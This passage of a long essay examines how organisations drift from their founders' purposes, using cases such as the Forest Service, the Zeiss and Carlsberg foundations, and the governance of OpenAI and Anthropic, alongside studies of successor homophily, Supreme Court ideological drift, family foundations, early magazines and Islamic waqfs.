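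Staff surveys suggest that the old consensus was weakening. In 1992 James Kennedy and colleagues reported that employees thought the Forest Service chiefly rewarded loyalty and meeting targets, while many wanted it to give more weight to healthy ecosystems and future generations. Survey respondents may describe themselves as more principled than they are, and by then the agency's logging had become unpopular. But some employees had already taken risks over the issue. In 1989 Jeff DeBonis, who planned timber sales in Oregon, started an association of employees who opposed overcutting.

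The harvest fell mainly because of outsiders. In 1991 a federal judge stopped most timber sales in the forests where the northern spotted owl lived, and by 2002 the national cut was again below 2 billion board feet. The training Kaufman described therefore lasted better through the boom than afterwards, and it did not determine how much the agency cut in either period.

In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to expand timber production. The next month Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins declared an emergency on about 112 million acres, more than half of national forest land, which allowed faster approval of logging. Forest Service leaders told regional offices to plan for a 25% increase in timber volume. In July Congress required the agency to sell more timber each year until 2034. The administration argued that the country depended too much on imported wood and that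 thinning would reduce wildfires. Environmental groups replied that commercial logging often removes the large trees that best survive fire.

Both sides could quote Pinchot, but a president can direct the agency only within the law, while a later Congress has as much right to set its purpose as the Congress of 1897 had. If Congress is the founder, a change it enacts is not drift, even if it would have dismayed the first rangers.

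### Carl Zeiss and the Danish foundations

A company's founder can avoid leaving control to heirs or investors by giving the company to a foundation. Ernst Abbe, a physicist and Carl Zeiss's business partner, created the Carl Zeiss Foundation in Jena in 1889, the year after Zeiss died. He later transferred his shares to it, and in 1896 he gave it a long statute.

Abbe wanted the optical works and its associated glassmaker, Schott, to remain economically secure, treat their workers well and support science. He wrote specific rights into the statute, including pensions, paid holidays and compensation for dismissed workers. Managers could not earn more than ten times the average worker's pay, and they had to ignore descent, religion and politics when making appointments. He put the foundation under the supervision of a state ministry.

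That supervision depended on the quality of the state. During the Second World War, Zeiss used forced labor in Jena. After the war, the American army took leading managers and scientists west, where they started a second company, and the Soviet authorities nationalized the original works in 1948. The two companies fought in court for years over the name. They came back together after German reunification, and in 2004 the foundation revised Abbe's statute to turn Zeiss and Schott into separate stock corporations. The foundation still owns both and may not sell its shares in them, so Abbe's ownership arrangement has outlasted many of his rules for running the business.

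Foundation ownership is especially common in Denmark, where foundations control Carlsberg, Novo Nordisk and many smaller companies. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science, and left it his brewery when he died in 1887. He wanted the brewery's managers to perfect the art of making beer "regardless of immediate profit". The foundation originally had to own at least 51% of the brewing company's shares. It weakened this safeguard in 2007, changing its charter so that it could own as little as a quarter of the shares as long as it kept 51% of the votes. This allowed Carlsberg to issue new shares and help buy a large British brewer.

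*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by the Copenhagen Business School economist Steen Thomsen and three colleagues, compared foundation-owned companies with other Danish companies. The foundation-owned ones changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Advocates of foundation ownership often cite the group's estimate that about 60% of these companies survive for forty years, compared with about 10% of others.

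The gap is too large to dismiss, but founders do not choose at random which companies to give away. Suppose 100 people start companies, 60 of the companies fail within twenty years, and ten of the remaining founders then set up foundations. All ten foundation-owned companies will have survived at least twenty years, since a founder cannot donate a company that has already closed. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing companies of the same age, size and industry. They will find it harder to account for what founders privately know about their companies' prospects, and a founder who expects a company to fail has little reason to build a foundation around it.

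Low executive turnover is also ambiguous. It means fewer handoffs and managers who can plan beyond the next quarter, but it could equally mean that foundation boards tolerate poor managers because no investor can threaten to replace them. Boards do sometimes act. Novo Nordisk replaced its chief executive in 2025 after its share price fell by more than half, and a few months later the Novo Nordisk Foundation forced out the company's chair and independent directors. That intervention was about sales and competition, however, and none of these figures shows whether foundation-owned companies stay closer to their founders' purposes.

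### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders started it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory that would try to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In April 2018 it published a Charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another careful project if that project came close to building AGI first. Despite its name, the Charter is a founding text rather than a legal charter, because it gives outsiders no clear right to enforce that promise.

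In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times their investment in the first round. OpenAI argued that donations could never pay for the computers it needed. Four years later the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder. It had the legal power to do this but not enough support to make the decision last. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

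OpenAI then sought to remove the limits on returns, saying that investors willing to provide as much money as it needed wanted ordinary shares. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. A group of former employees, law professors and nonprofit leaders asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan, objecting that profits above the limits had belonged to the nonprofit, and so to the public. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control.

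The restructuring went through that October. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under conditions set by the attorneys general, directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' interests, on safety and security. The conditions also allow a safety committee of the nonprofit to halt a model's release and require OpenAI to notify the attorneys general before significantly changing its governance.

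The attorneys general were much more active here than the attorney general's office was in the Barnes case, but they accepted the new purpose of making money for investors and bargained over its terms. Around the same time, the nonprofit changed how it described its mission in its tax return. In the return for 2023, it had promised AI that "safely benefits humanity" and repeated the phrase about financial return. In the return for 2024, it dropped both and used wording close to that of the 2018 Charter, that AGI should benefit all of humanity.

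### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, another co-founder, sued to reverse the restructuring. He had given OpenAI about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of "stealing a charity". According to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he also sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal.

On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that the cutoff dates for harm fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. Musk said he would appeal.

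The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk testified that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, while OpenAI said he should have known much earlier. A time limit is reasonable because investors and employees need certainty, but it favors an organization that changes gradually. A founder may have little harm to show after the first small step, and may be too late to sue by the time the change is obvious.

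Musk was also a poor defender of the original nonprofit. In early 2018 he had proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit company or by making it part of Tesla, and the other founders refused. OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk's motives make him a weak witness to what the founders had agreed, though he could still be right about the nonprofit.

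### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Its certificate of incorporation commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

Anthropic then gave a trust the power to elect directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic expected some of its decisions to affect people far beyond the company, and wanted directors who would weigh those people's interests against the stockholders'. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and, as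 is usual at foundations, elect their own successors.

The trust reached its full power only in April 2026, when directors it had appointed became a majority, as the business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by October one of the trust's four seats was vacant and the chief executive could break a tied vote. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to elect directors willing to do so, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that they would also need the staff's support.

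Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts five classes of stock, only one of which is for sale, and compares the structure with those of other companies whose founders or owning families kept control. The seven founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Public stockholders cannot outvote either the founders or the trust, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

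This protects Anthropic from an investor who wants to abandon its mission for profit, but it gives outsiders little protection from the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the critic thezvi reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trustees look suited to good corporate governance but not to judging AI safety. Loops notes that the trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check exactly how stockholders could change or dissolve the trust.

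### The pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped one of its best-known commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing the company's legal purpose. The policy, first published in 2023, had committed Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. Anthropic now says it would consider delaying development in some circumstances, but not if competitors were close behind.

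Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It also promised to publish regular reports on risks and goals for reducing them. The argument is reasonable, and an organization could change its methods in this way out of loyalty to its purpose. But the argument was nearly as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge despite already having competitors. Chris Painter of METR, which had seen a draft, worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might increase gradually, with no single moment when people would notice it.

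Anthropic's later statements are compatible only if the company never has to choose between confidence in a model's safety and keeping up with competitors. Thezvi concludes from its October filing that it will not slow down on its own, beyond letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that it tells investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI. On the day the shares began trading, however, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

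### Founders who change their minds

These changes did not require new leaders. All seven of Anthropic's founders were still at the company when it dropped the pledge, and Altman and Brockman were running OpenAI when it restructured. This is consistent with Michels's argument. Both companies changed under pressure from competition and a need for capital that their founders had underestimated.

Strictly, a change that the founders authorize is not mission drift. This definition is easy to apply to Anthropic, whose founders appear to have stayed together. At OpenAI, some founders approved of the restructuring, one sued to reverse it, and most of the others had left. Counting only the founders who remained would let the winners of a dispute decide what the original purpose was. It seems better to say that OpenAI abandoned its 2015 commitment to work without a need for financial return, and that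 its founders disagreed over whether this commitment was part of its purpose or only a means to it.

### What a charter binds and who can amend it

The legal texts bind these organizations to rather general purposes. Most of the commitments that people accuse them of breaking were in other documents, which leaders could change more easily.

| Organization | Purpose with legal force | Who can amend it | Commitment outside the charter |
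|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Service | Acts of Congress | Congress | Pinchot's letter of 1905 |
| Carlsberg Foundation | Foundation charter | The foundation's board, with official approval | Custom and reputation |
| OpenAI | Certificates of the nonprofit and the company | Their boards and the company's stockholders, with notice to two attorneys general | The 2018 Charter |
| Anthropic | Certificate of incorporation | The board and stockholders | The pledge to pause |

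Enforcement is narrower still at a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Someone harmed by an AI system may have other claims, but cannot sue the directors for neglecting humanity's long-term benefit. Most of the people who can enforce the purpose would therefore earn lower returns if they did.

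Changing Anthropic's purpose would ordinarily take a proposal from the board, most of whose members the trust appoints, and a stockholder vote in which the founders hold a majority. The trust and the founders could each block a change the other wanted, unless the founders used the employees' votes to overrule the trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the founders' special share will disappear once most of them have left. The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so an investor would need longer to replace them. At that point the trustees, chosen by earlier trustees, will have more control over the company than anyone else.

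## Whether leaders choose successors like themselves

Trustees who elect their own successors, as at Anthropic's trust and most private foundations, decide who will interpret the founders' purpose next. Many people prefer candidates who resemble them, a tendency called homophily, and some AI models show a similar bias towards their own outputs. Homophily could keep a purpose steady if people who resemble each other also want the same things. Researchers have studied homophily mostly in large companies, whose records show who chose whom and what the two had in common.

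### Trust under uncertainty

In *Men and Women of the Corporation* (1977), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter described how managers promote people like themselves. She studied a large company she called Indsco, which had only recently begun to admit women to management, according to *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace*. Senior managers there could not easily measure a junior manager's performance or predict what he would do in a crisis. Kanter argued that they dealt with this uncertainty by promoting people they trusted, and that they trusted people of their own sex and background. She called the result "homosocial reproduction" because each generation of managers produced another like itself.

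If she is right, the preference should be strongest where results are hardest to check. A sales director can judge candidates by their sales figures, but a trustee who wants someone loyal to a dead founder's purpose has no such measure and may settle for a candidate who seems familiar.

A group's members can also become more alike without anyone preferring it. In *Top Management Team Composition and Organizational Ecology*, Boone, Wezel and van Witteloostuijn describe research on voluntary organizations which found that members recruit people they already know, who tend to be similar, and that unusual members leave first. Over four years, among 93 management teams at American bank holding companies, those that promoted from within became more uniform, and members who differed from their colleagues were more likely to leave. A leader could therefore choose each successor without bias and still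 choose from a pool that had already lost most of the people unlike him.

### Whose likeness prevails

A chief executive and a board of directors may each want new directors like themselves. In *Who Shall Govern?*, Westphal and Zajac (1995) followed 413 of the largest American companies from 1986 to 1991, comparing people on recorded characteristics such as age, education and career background. New directors tended to resemble the chief executive if he was more powerful than the board, and the existing directors if the board was more powerful. Companies whose boards were more like the chief executive also tended to pay him more, so he had a financial reason to want such a board, whether or not he thought of it that way.

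Zajac and Westphal (1996), in *Who Shall Succeed?*, found the same pattern when companies replaced the chief executive. They considered a board more powerful if, for example, someone other than the chief executive chaired it and more of its members were independent outsiders. Powerful boards tended to choose a new chief executive whose profile was closer to their own. Successors from outside the company usually differed from the person they replaced but resembled the board. Hiring an outsider may therefore look like a break with the past even when the new chief executive shares the existing directors' background.

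Pressure to diversify does not necessarily end the preference for similar people. *How Directors' Prior Experience with Other Demographically Similar CEOs Affects Their Appointments* argues that chief executives may respond by appointing directors who differ from them but have already worked with chief executives like them.

### Outgoing chief executives in Germany

In Germany, a supervisory board chooses the chief executive, and the law bars executives from sitting on it, so an outgoing chief executive has no vote on the succession. *What Determines Demographic Similarity Between Incumbent CEOs and Their Successors?* (Hutzschenreuter, Kleindienst and Greger, 2014) uses 137 successions at 67 companies between 1985 and 2007 to test whether informal influence is enough for outgoing chief executives to get successors like themselves.

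Their measure of similarity had four equally weighted parts. For education, they scored two business graduates as identical, a business graduate and an economist as close, and a business graduate and a physicist as further apart. For the other three, they compared how many years each person had spent in each business function, industry and part of the world. They judged the outgoing leader's informal power by his years in office, the recent improvement in profitability, and the proportion of the management team he had appointed.

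Longer-serving leaders had successors more like themselves. Ten extra years in office was associated with about 0.4 standard deviations more similarity, a moderate effect. Improving profits also predicted a more similar successor. The makeup of the management team predicted similarity when tested alone, but not clearly when tested alongside the other factors. Together, all the measured factors explained only 19% of the variation in similarity.

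The evidence that outgoing leaders caused the resemblance is weaker. A board that likes the company's results may choose a similar successor without the outgoing leader's persuasion, and Hutzschenreuter and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe the politics behind the decisions. If outgoing leaders caused the resemblance, it should have been weakest for the chief executives who were forced out, about a third of the total, because they presumably had little influence left. It was slightly stronger for them, although this could be chance.

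Some leaders interfere with the handoff more directly. Donald Hambrick, who also co-wrote the study of former chief executives who stay on as chair, distinguishes leaders by how willing they are to think about leaving and how much they want to choose their replacement, as Butcher reports for the Academy of Management. A leader who cannot imagine leaving may go along with succession planning but undermine the one or two most promising candidates. Another accepts that he will leave but has firm ideas about his successor, who often turns out to be "essentially a clone" of him. Hambrick adds that boards find it hard to confront a chief executive who is performing well. He does not say how common these patterns are.

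### Likeness in background and likeness in purpose

None of these studies measures whether successors want what their predecessors wanted. Two engineers of the same age from the same university may disagree completely about what their company is for, and a finance director and a chemist may both have joined because they believed in its founder. A board can probably infer something about a candidate's goals from their background, since people who trained together may have absorbed similar ideas, but the studies do not show how much.

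According to Boone and colleagues, a larger 1998 study by Benjamin Schneider and colleagues gave personality tests to almost 13,000 managers at 142 American organizations and found that managers in the same organization tended to have similar personalities. But similar personalities don't guarantee a shared purpose either, since two cautious people can work for opposite causes.

Suppose Ada Marsh's successors at the Marsh Fund choose new heads by background, always appointing a retired schoolteacher because Marsh was one. Of the retired teachers who would take the job, 70% care about teaching dockers to read, compared with 40% of other candidates. Being a retired teacher is therefore a useful clue, but nobody asks candidates whether they care about teaching dockers. A head who does not care lets the dockers' classes lapse, and no later head restarts them.

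| Handoff | Chance the new head is a former teacher | Chance the new head cares about the dockers | Chance the dockers' classes have survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 100% | 70% | 49% |
| 3 | 100% | 70% | 34% |
| 4 | 100% | 70% | 24% |
| 5 | 100% | 70% | 17% |

After five handoffs, the fund has always been led by schoolteachers but has probably stopped teaching dockers. Anyone who checked its fidelity by looking at portraits of its heads would see no change. If each head had instead asked about the dockers and had a 95% chance of choosing a successor who cared about them, the classes would have had a 77% chance of surviving.

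Most of the loss in the last column comes from the assumption that nobody restarts the classes. If a head who cared could always revive them, the chance that they were running would stay at 70%, however many handoffs there were.

The pool of candidates could also get worse. A fund known for coaching children for examinations will attract teachers who enjoy coaching. If the share of candidates who care about dockers fell by ten points after each handoff, only 30% of those at the fifth handoff would care. Watching a candidate at work, as Japanese merchants could with an adopted heir, should reveal more about what he wants than his previous occupation does.

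### Supreme Court justices after appointment

The example also assumes that the new heads do not change their minds after taking the job. US Supreme Court justices provide a test of that assumption. Most presidents look for nominees who share their political views, and nobody can remove a justice for abandoning those views. Votes are also a closer measure of a justice's purpose than age or schooling.

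Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007), in *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, used votes to place each justice on a scale from liberal to conservative in every term. A justice might cast more liberal votes because the cases have changed, so their method also estimates the point on the scale at which a justice would be equally likely to vote either way in each case. It compares justices who never served together through colleagues they had in common. If all the justices moved equally in the same direction, the method would attribute the change to the cases, so it cannot detect drift by the whole Court.

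Between 1937 and 2005, 26 US Supreme Court justices served for at least ten terms. Twelve moved left, seven moved right, and three moved in both directions at different times. Only Frank Murphy, Potter Stewart, Clarence Thomas and Stephen Breyer stayed roughly where they began.

Newspaper editorials written before confirmation predicted the justices' first terms fairly well. They implied an ideology score of 1.69 for Harry Blackmun, whom Richard Nixon appointed as a moderate conservative, and his first-term votes gave him 1.86. In 1972 he dissented when the Court struck down existing death penalty laws, but by 1994 he had become one of the Court's liberals and wrote that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death". By the justices' tenth terms, the typical error in the predictions was 37% larger than in their first. But the editorials still distinguished liberals from conservatives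 on average, so presidents' choices had a lasting effect even if presidents could not rely on any one justice.

Some justices moved in a direction that would have pleased the presidents who appointed them. Ronald Reagan appointed Antonin Scalia, a conservative who then moved further to the right. Dwight Eisenhower chose the liberal William Brennan to win over Catholic voters, so Brennan's liberalism doesn't show that Eisenhower tried and failed to find a justice who agreed with him.

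In *The Use and Limits of Martin-Quinn Scores to Assess Supreme Court Justices*, Farnsworth (2007) criticized the use of these scores to study drift. According to *Ideological Drift Within the United States Supreme Court*, he objected that they show changes in behavior without showing that the changes matter. This seems right for some justices, such as Scalia, who was so conservative from the start that moving further right probably changed few of his votes. Sandra Day O'Connor's drift is harder to dismiss because she often cast the deciding vote. Epstein and colleagues estimate that if she had kept her early views, she would probably not have cast the fifth vote to uphold a law school's affirmative action program in 2003.

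Justices may also change how they vote without changing their minds. *Drift, Draft, or Drag* finds that justices sometimes shift to offset a new colleague, especially between 1938 and 1948 and between 1975 and 1995. A justice who moves left because the Court has gained a conservative may be trying to keep the law as it was. The scores would count this as drift, even though the justice's intention would be closer to fidelity.

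### Whether closer vetting helped

When George H. W. Bush appointed David Souter to the Supreme Court in 1990, editorial writers expected him to be more conservative than Justice O'Connor. He became one of the Court's most liberal members, and "no more Souters" became a slogan among conservatives who wanted nominees with longer and clearer records. Presidents of both parties have since examined candidates' views more closely.

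The 2007 estimates offer only weak evidence that this reduced drift. Two of the six justices in the study appointed since 1986, Thomas and Breyer, were stable, compared with two of the twenty appointed earlier. If the four stable justices were distributed at random, at least two would fall in the recent group about one time in five. Thomas and Breyer had also had less time to change, since each had served no more than 15 terms by 2005, while the average in the study was about 21.

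Justices appointed since then have moved too. Later scores from the same method show John Roberts moving towards the center for much of his first fifteen years and Sonia Sotomayor moving further left. But none has crossed to the other side as Blackmun and Souter did. After John Paul Stevens retired in 2010, every justice appointed by a Democrat had a more liberal voting record than every justice appointed by a Republican, which had rarely been true before.

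Closer vetting may therefore have prevented defections without preventing drift. The parties also moved further apart in these decades, so a justice now has to move further to reach the other side, and presidents may simply be choosing people who start closer to the ends of the scale. Like Scalia, such justices can move far without changing many votes.

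## Rates of drift and survival across many organizations

The study of Supreme Court justices could count how many had drifted because it covered every justice who served long enough. Few researchers have attempted a similar count for organizations. The main studies cover American family foundations and early American magazines. They record what the foundations paid for or whether the magazines closed, so drift has to be inferred.

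### 424 family foundations

Economist Renée Irvin of the University of Oregon and her student Eren Kavvas examined the records of 424 US family foundations, some going back to 1955. They published the results in 2020 as *Mission Change over Time in U.S. Family Foundations*. On average, the foundations had just over $6 million in assets and gave away about $560,000 a year.

According to Irvin's summary of the findings in The Conversation, 65% of the foundations still supported organizations near the founder's home 25 years after the first record. The foundations eventually gave less there, probably because later board members lived elsewhere. Religious giving also fell, more among foundations that supported Christian causes than among those that supported Jewish ones. One foundation paid for Catholic churches and schools in 1964 but no longer listed them by the 1990s.

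Foundations that had favored local hospitals, literacy and care for the elderly in the 1950s turned increasingly to conservation, civil rights and women's rights, and more recently to homelessness, racial inequality and climate change. Irvin saw no comparable shift towards conservative causes. Wooster had complained that the largest foundations moved left, and Irvin's data suggest that smaller ones did too.

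If every foundation began by giving locally and had the same chance of stopping each year, the 65% figure implies that this chance was about 1.7%. The true rate was lower if some foundations never gave locally. It could be higher because the sample left out foundations that lasted less than ten years.

How much drift a researcher finds also depends on what she codes. For example, a foundation might have funded its founder's local hospital in Ohio in 1960 and now fund hospitals in Arizona, where his grandchildren live. A researcher would count this as drift if she coded places but not if she coded causes. The results would be reversed if the foundation had stayed in Ohio and switched to homeless shelters.

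Irvin also found that the longer a foundation existed, the more its priorities changed. Changes add up even at a constant rate, so this does not mean that older foundations drift faster.

### Changing boards and changing times

American society changed in the same decades, so successors may not have caused all of this. Newer foundations are a useful comparison because many of their founders are still in charge. In the National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Trends 2020* survey, 64% of family foundations created since 2010 put poverty, hunger or homelessness among their main concerns, compared with 17% of older ones. In ThinkAdvisor's *How US Family Foundation Philanthropy Is Evolving* (2019), 46% of the newer foundations concentrated on a particular area, compared with 81% of those founded before 1970.

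Living founders therefore favor some of the causes that older foundations have taken up, and they care less about place. Many dead founders might have changed their giving in the same direction. But the older foundations still differ a lot from the new ones, so habit or respect for the founder has probably slowed the change.

The 2020 survey also asked about donor intent. *Good Governance* (2019) reports that 76% of foundations with an active founder said they followed it closely, compared with 51% of those without one. The gap is in the expected direction, but the answers are hard to interpret because about a quarter of the foundations with an active founder did not say this, and a founder can hardly betray his own intentions. Some respondents may have been thinking of a written statement that the founder no longer agreed with.

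NCFP's *Trends 2025* (2024) reported a "distinct shift" from a donor-centered outlook to a community-centered one. NCFP called the shift encouraging and wanted it to happen faster, though a defender of donor intent could cite the same result as evidence of drift.

Some donors left their foundations no purpose to drift from. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Life Spans* quotes a board head who had known his foundation's donors for years. He said the couple had not been philanthropic and had created the foundation to keep their money from a wayward son. Trustees elsewhere went to great lengths to discover what donors would have wanted when the donors had not said. Moody and Peng call donor intent "conceptually fuzzy" even among scholars. A researcher who records a change in grants at a foundation like the couple's is measuring departure from the first trustees' habits.

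In another survey, described in Atlantic Philanthropies' *Perpetuity or Spend Down*, foundations that planned to close were somewhat more likely than others to treat the donor's interest in a cause as a very important reason for a grant. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the foundation's age and whether the donor was alive. This is weak evidence against using a closing date to keep a foundation faithful to its donor, because controlling for those two factors removes most of the benefit that a closing date is supposed to bring.

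### Children and cousins on the board

Lungeanu and Ward (2012), in *A Governance-Based Typology of Family Foundations*, asked how widely foundations spread their grants. They took the 200 largest independent foundations in the United States in 2007, of which 111 were family foundations, and divided the grants among 24 categories such as arts and animals. They measured the spread by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

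Here pᵢ is the share of the money that goes to category *i*. A foundation that gives everything to one category scores 0. An equal split between two categories gives a score of 0.69, and an equal split among four gives 1.39.

Family foundations were more focused than the others. Kellogg Insight's *All in the Family* (2012) describes how the researchers then grouped the family foundations by who sat on the board: the founder, alone or with a spouse; founders and their children; mostly siblings; or mostly cousins. Grants were generally more varied in later generations and where outsiders held more of the seats.

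However, boards of founders and children spread their grants significantly more widely than boards of siblings did. If a founder's departure were the main cause of the spread, the sibling boards should have had the more varied grants. Lungeanu and Ward suggest that large family boards spread their grants because relatives have different interests, and the foundation has to accommodate them to keep the peace. A founder who invites three children onto the board may have to accommodate their interests while he is still in charge.

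The data cover a single year, so the researchers compared foundations with each other and did not track how any of them changed. Entropy is also a poor measure of drift. A foundation that moved all its money from hospitals to ballet would score 0 before and after. The Duke Endowment, whose founder named several kinds of beneficiary, would score well above 0 even if its trustees followed his instructions perfectly.

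### Magazines that lost their founders

Haveman and Khaire (2004), in *Survival beyond succession*, studied whether organizations are more likely to close after losing a founder. They followed 2,593 American magazines founded between 1741 and 1860, tracking each one yearly until it closed or the period ended. Of these, 2,040 closed, and in an average year about 12% of the magazines in print closed. They did not count mergers or temporary stops in publication as closures.

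The researchers expected the loss of a founder to do more harm at magazines with a strong ideology, because an equally zealous replacement would be hard to find. To measure ideology, they counted words such as "devout", "reform" and "emancipation" in the opening statements of 120 magazines, then used the counts to classify whole types of magazine. Religious and social reform magazines ranked high; political, women's and children's magazines ranked in the middle; and literary, general, medical, scientific and agricultural magazines ranked low. The method was crude, since only six of the 12 social reform magazines they checked scored high and five scored low.

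The departure of a founding editor raised a magazine's failure rate by an estimated 74% (a coefficient of 0.553 on a log scale), after accounting for the magazine's age, location, frequency and period. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 12% to 170%. A 74% increase would raise the yearly chance of closing from 12% to about 20% for a magazine with an average risk. The departure of a founding publisher, who looked after the money and the printing, had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

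Haveman and Khaire report that losing the editor did more damage at more ideological magazines. The label in their results table gives 1 for high ideology and 3 for low, which would reverse the finding, but the label is probably a mistake. Their text consistently treats higher numbers as more ideological, and magazines with higher numbers were more likely to have ties to churches, colleges or societies, as one would expect of religious magazines. They also found weak evidence that such ties reduced the damage at strongly ideological magazines.

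Melton thought that a founder's death seldom ends a new religion. The magazine data suggest that losing a founder can endanger an organization, even after accounting for the high failure rate of young ones. But editors may have left because they could see that their magazine was failing, in which case the decline partly caused the departures. The archives also cover only about 40% of the magazines ever published and are most likely to omit the short-lived ones.

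The study also measured whether magazines closed, not whether they drifted. If zealous magazines tended to close when they lost their founders, fewer of them remained that could drift.

### What a yearly rate implies

Donors deciding whether to give now or invest and give later need to estimate the chance that a fund will stop serving its purpose. Dickens (2020), in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, treats changes in values as one of the main reasons to expect less from money in the future, and says the question needs much more research. If a fund's chance of drifting from its purpose is *r* every year, the share of funds still serving their purpose after *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ, so small differences in *r* matter a great deal over a century.

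| Yearly chance of loss | Still faithful after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 88% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% |

Dickens based the lowest figure on an estimate that nations have a 0.5% chance each year of ceasing to exist, and suggested that an institution designed to last might fail about as often. A reader objected that many countries and churches have survived for centuries only by changing their values. The objection seems right, so 0.5% is more plausible as a minimum than as a best guess.

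In another exchange, a participant in the effective altruism movement, which studies how donors can do the most good, doubted that his own funds faced as much as a 2% yearly chance of appropriation or other loss. A second writer replied that no mission-driven group had ever achieved a rate that low when losses from changed values are included. The reply drew on charities with clear founding values and religious groups with explicit creeds and planned successions, because very few foundations are a century old.

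The evidence from foundations does not settle this disagreement. Irvin's 65% implies a rate of just under 2%, but that figure covers only where foundations gave, and some may have changed causes while still giving in the same town. The second writer also wanted to know what share of the money would still serve the original mission. By that measure, a fund that spends half its income on something new scores 50%, although a researcher might count it as faithful because it still makes some of the old grants.

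Survival rates also vary too much between types of organization to provide a common starting point. About 12% of the magazines closed each year, compared with about 0.2% of the Benedictine abbeys, which lasted 463 years on average. A donor estimating how long a new fund will last would get very different answers depending on whether they compared it with a magazine or an abbey.

### Islamic endowments and failures that come together

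A critic of permanent charities pointed to the many failed waqfs, Islamic endowments of property given permanently to support something like a mosque or a school. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, replied that these failures are weaker evidence than they seem because they were not independent. A conqueror might seize thousands of waqfs at once.

In Trammell's example, there is a 0.5% chance each year of a conquest that destroys every waqf, so a waqf has about a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If someone had divided one rich waqf into a billion tiny ones, a single conquest would still destroy them all. An observer who treated each waqf as a separate test would conclude that the chance of survival was less than one in a billion.

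The same error can make waqfs look much too safe. Suppose two provinces have 1,000 waqfs each, and the only danger is a 0.5% yearly chance of a conquest that destroys every waqf in the province. Each province then has about a 61% chance of keeping all its waqfs for a century and a 39% chance of losing them all. If only one province is conquered, a historian who counts only the survivors finds 1,000 waqfs, all from the other province. If she treats them as independent, she will be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below 0.003%. A colleague who uses the same method on the conquered province will put the risk above 5%. Both estimates are far off because the waqfs in a province survive or fall together, so 1,000 of them provide only one observation.

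The critic answered that correlation affects confidence in a survival rate but does not change the observed percentage. Trammell also suggested that some failed charities were never meant to be permanent. The critic replied that Islamic law did not allow temporary waqfs, and that founders of temples and monasteries hardly expected them to close after a century or two.

The critic has the better argument on permanence. On correlation, the percentage describes what happened, but a donor wants to know what will happen to a new fund, and the number of separate disasters matters more to that question than the number of waqfs. Evidence from several regions and centuries strengthens the critic's case, which includes the Buddhist institutions of India and a failure that didn't involve conquest. The trustees of the American Wellington Burt's fortune reduced it from the equivalent of about $400 million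 to about $100 million over almost a century.

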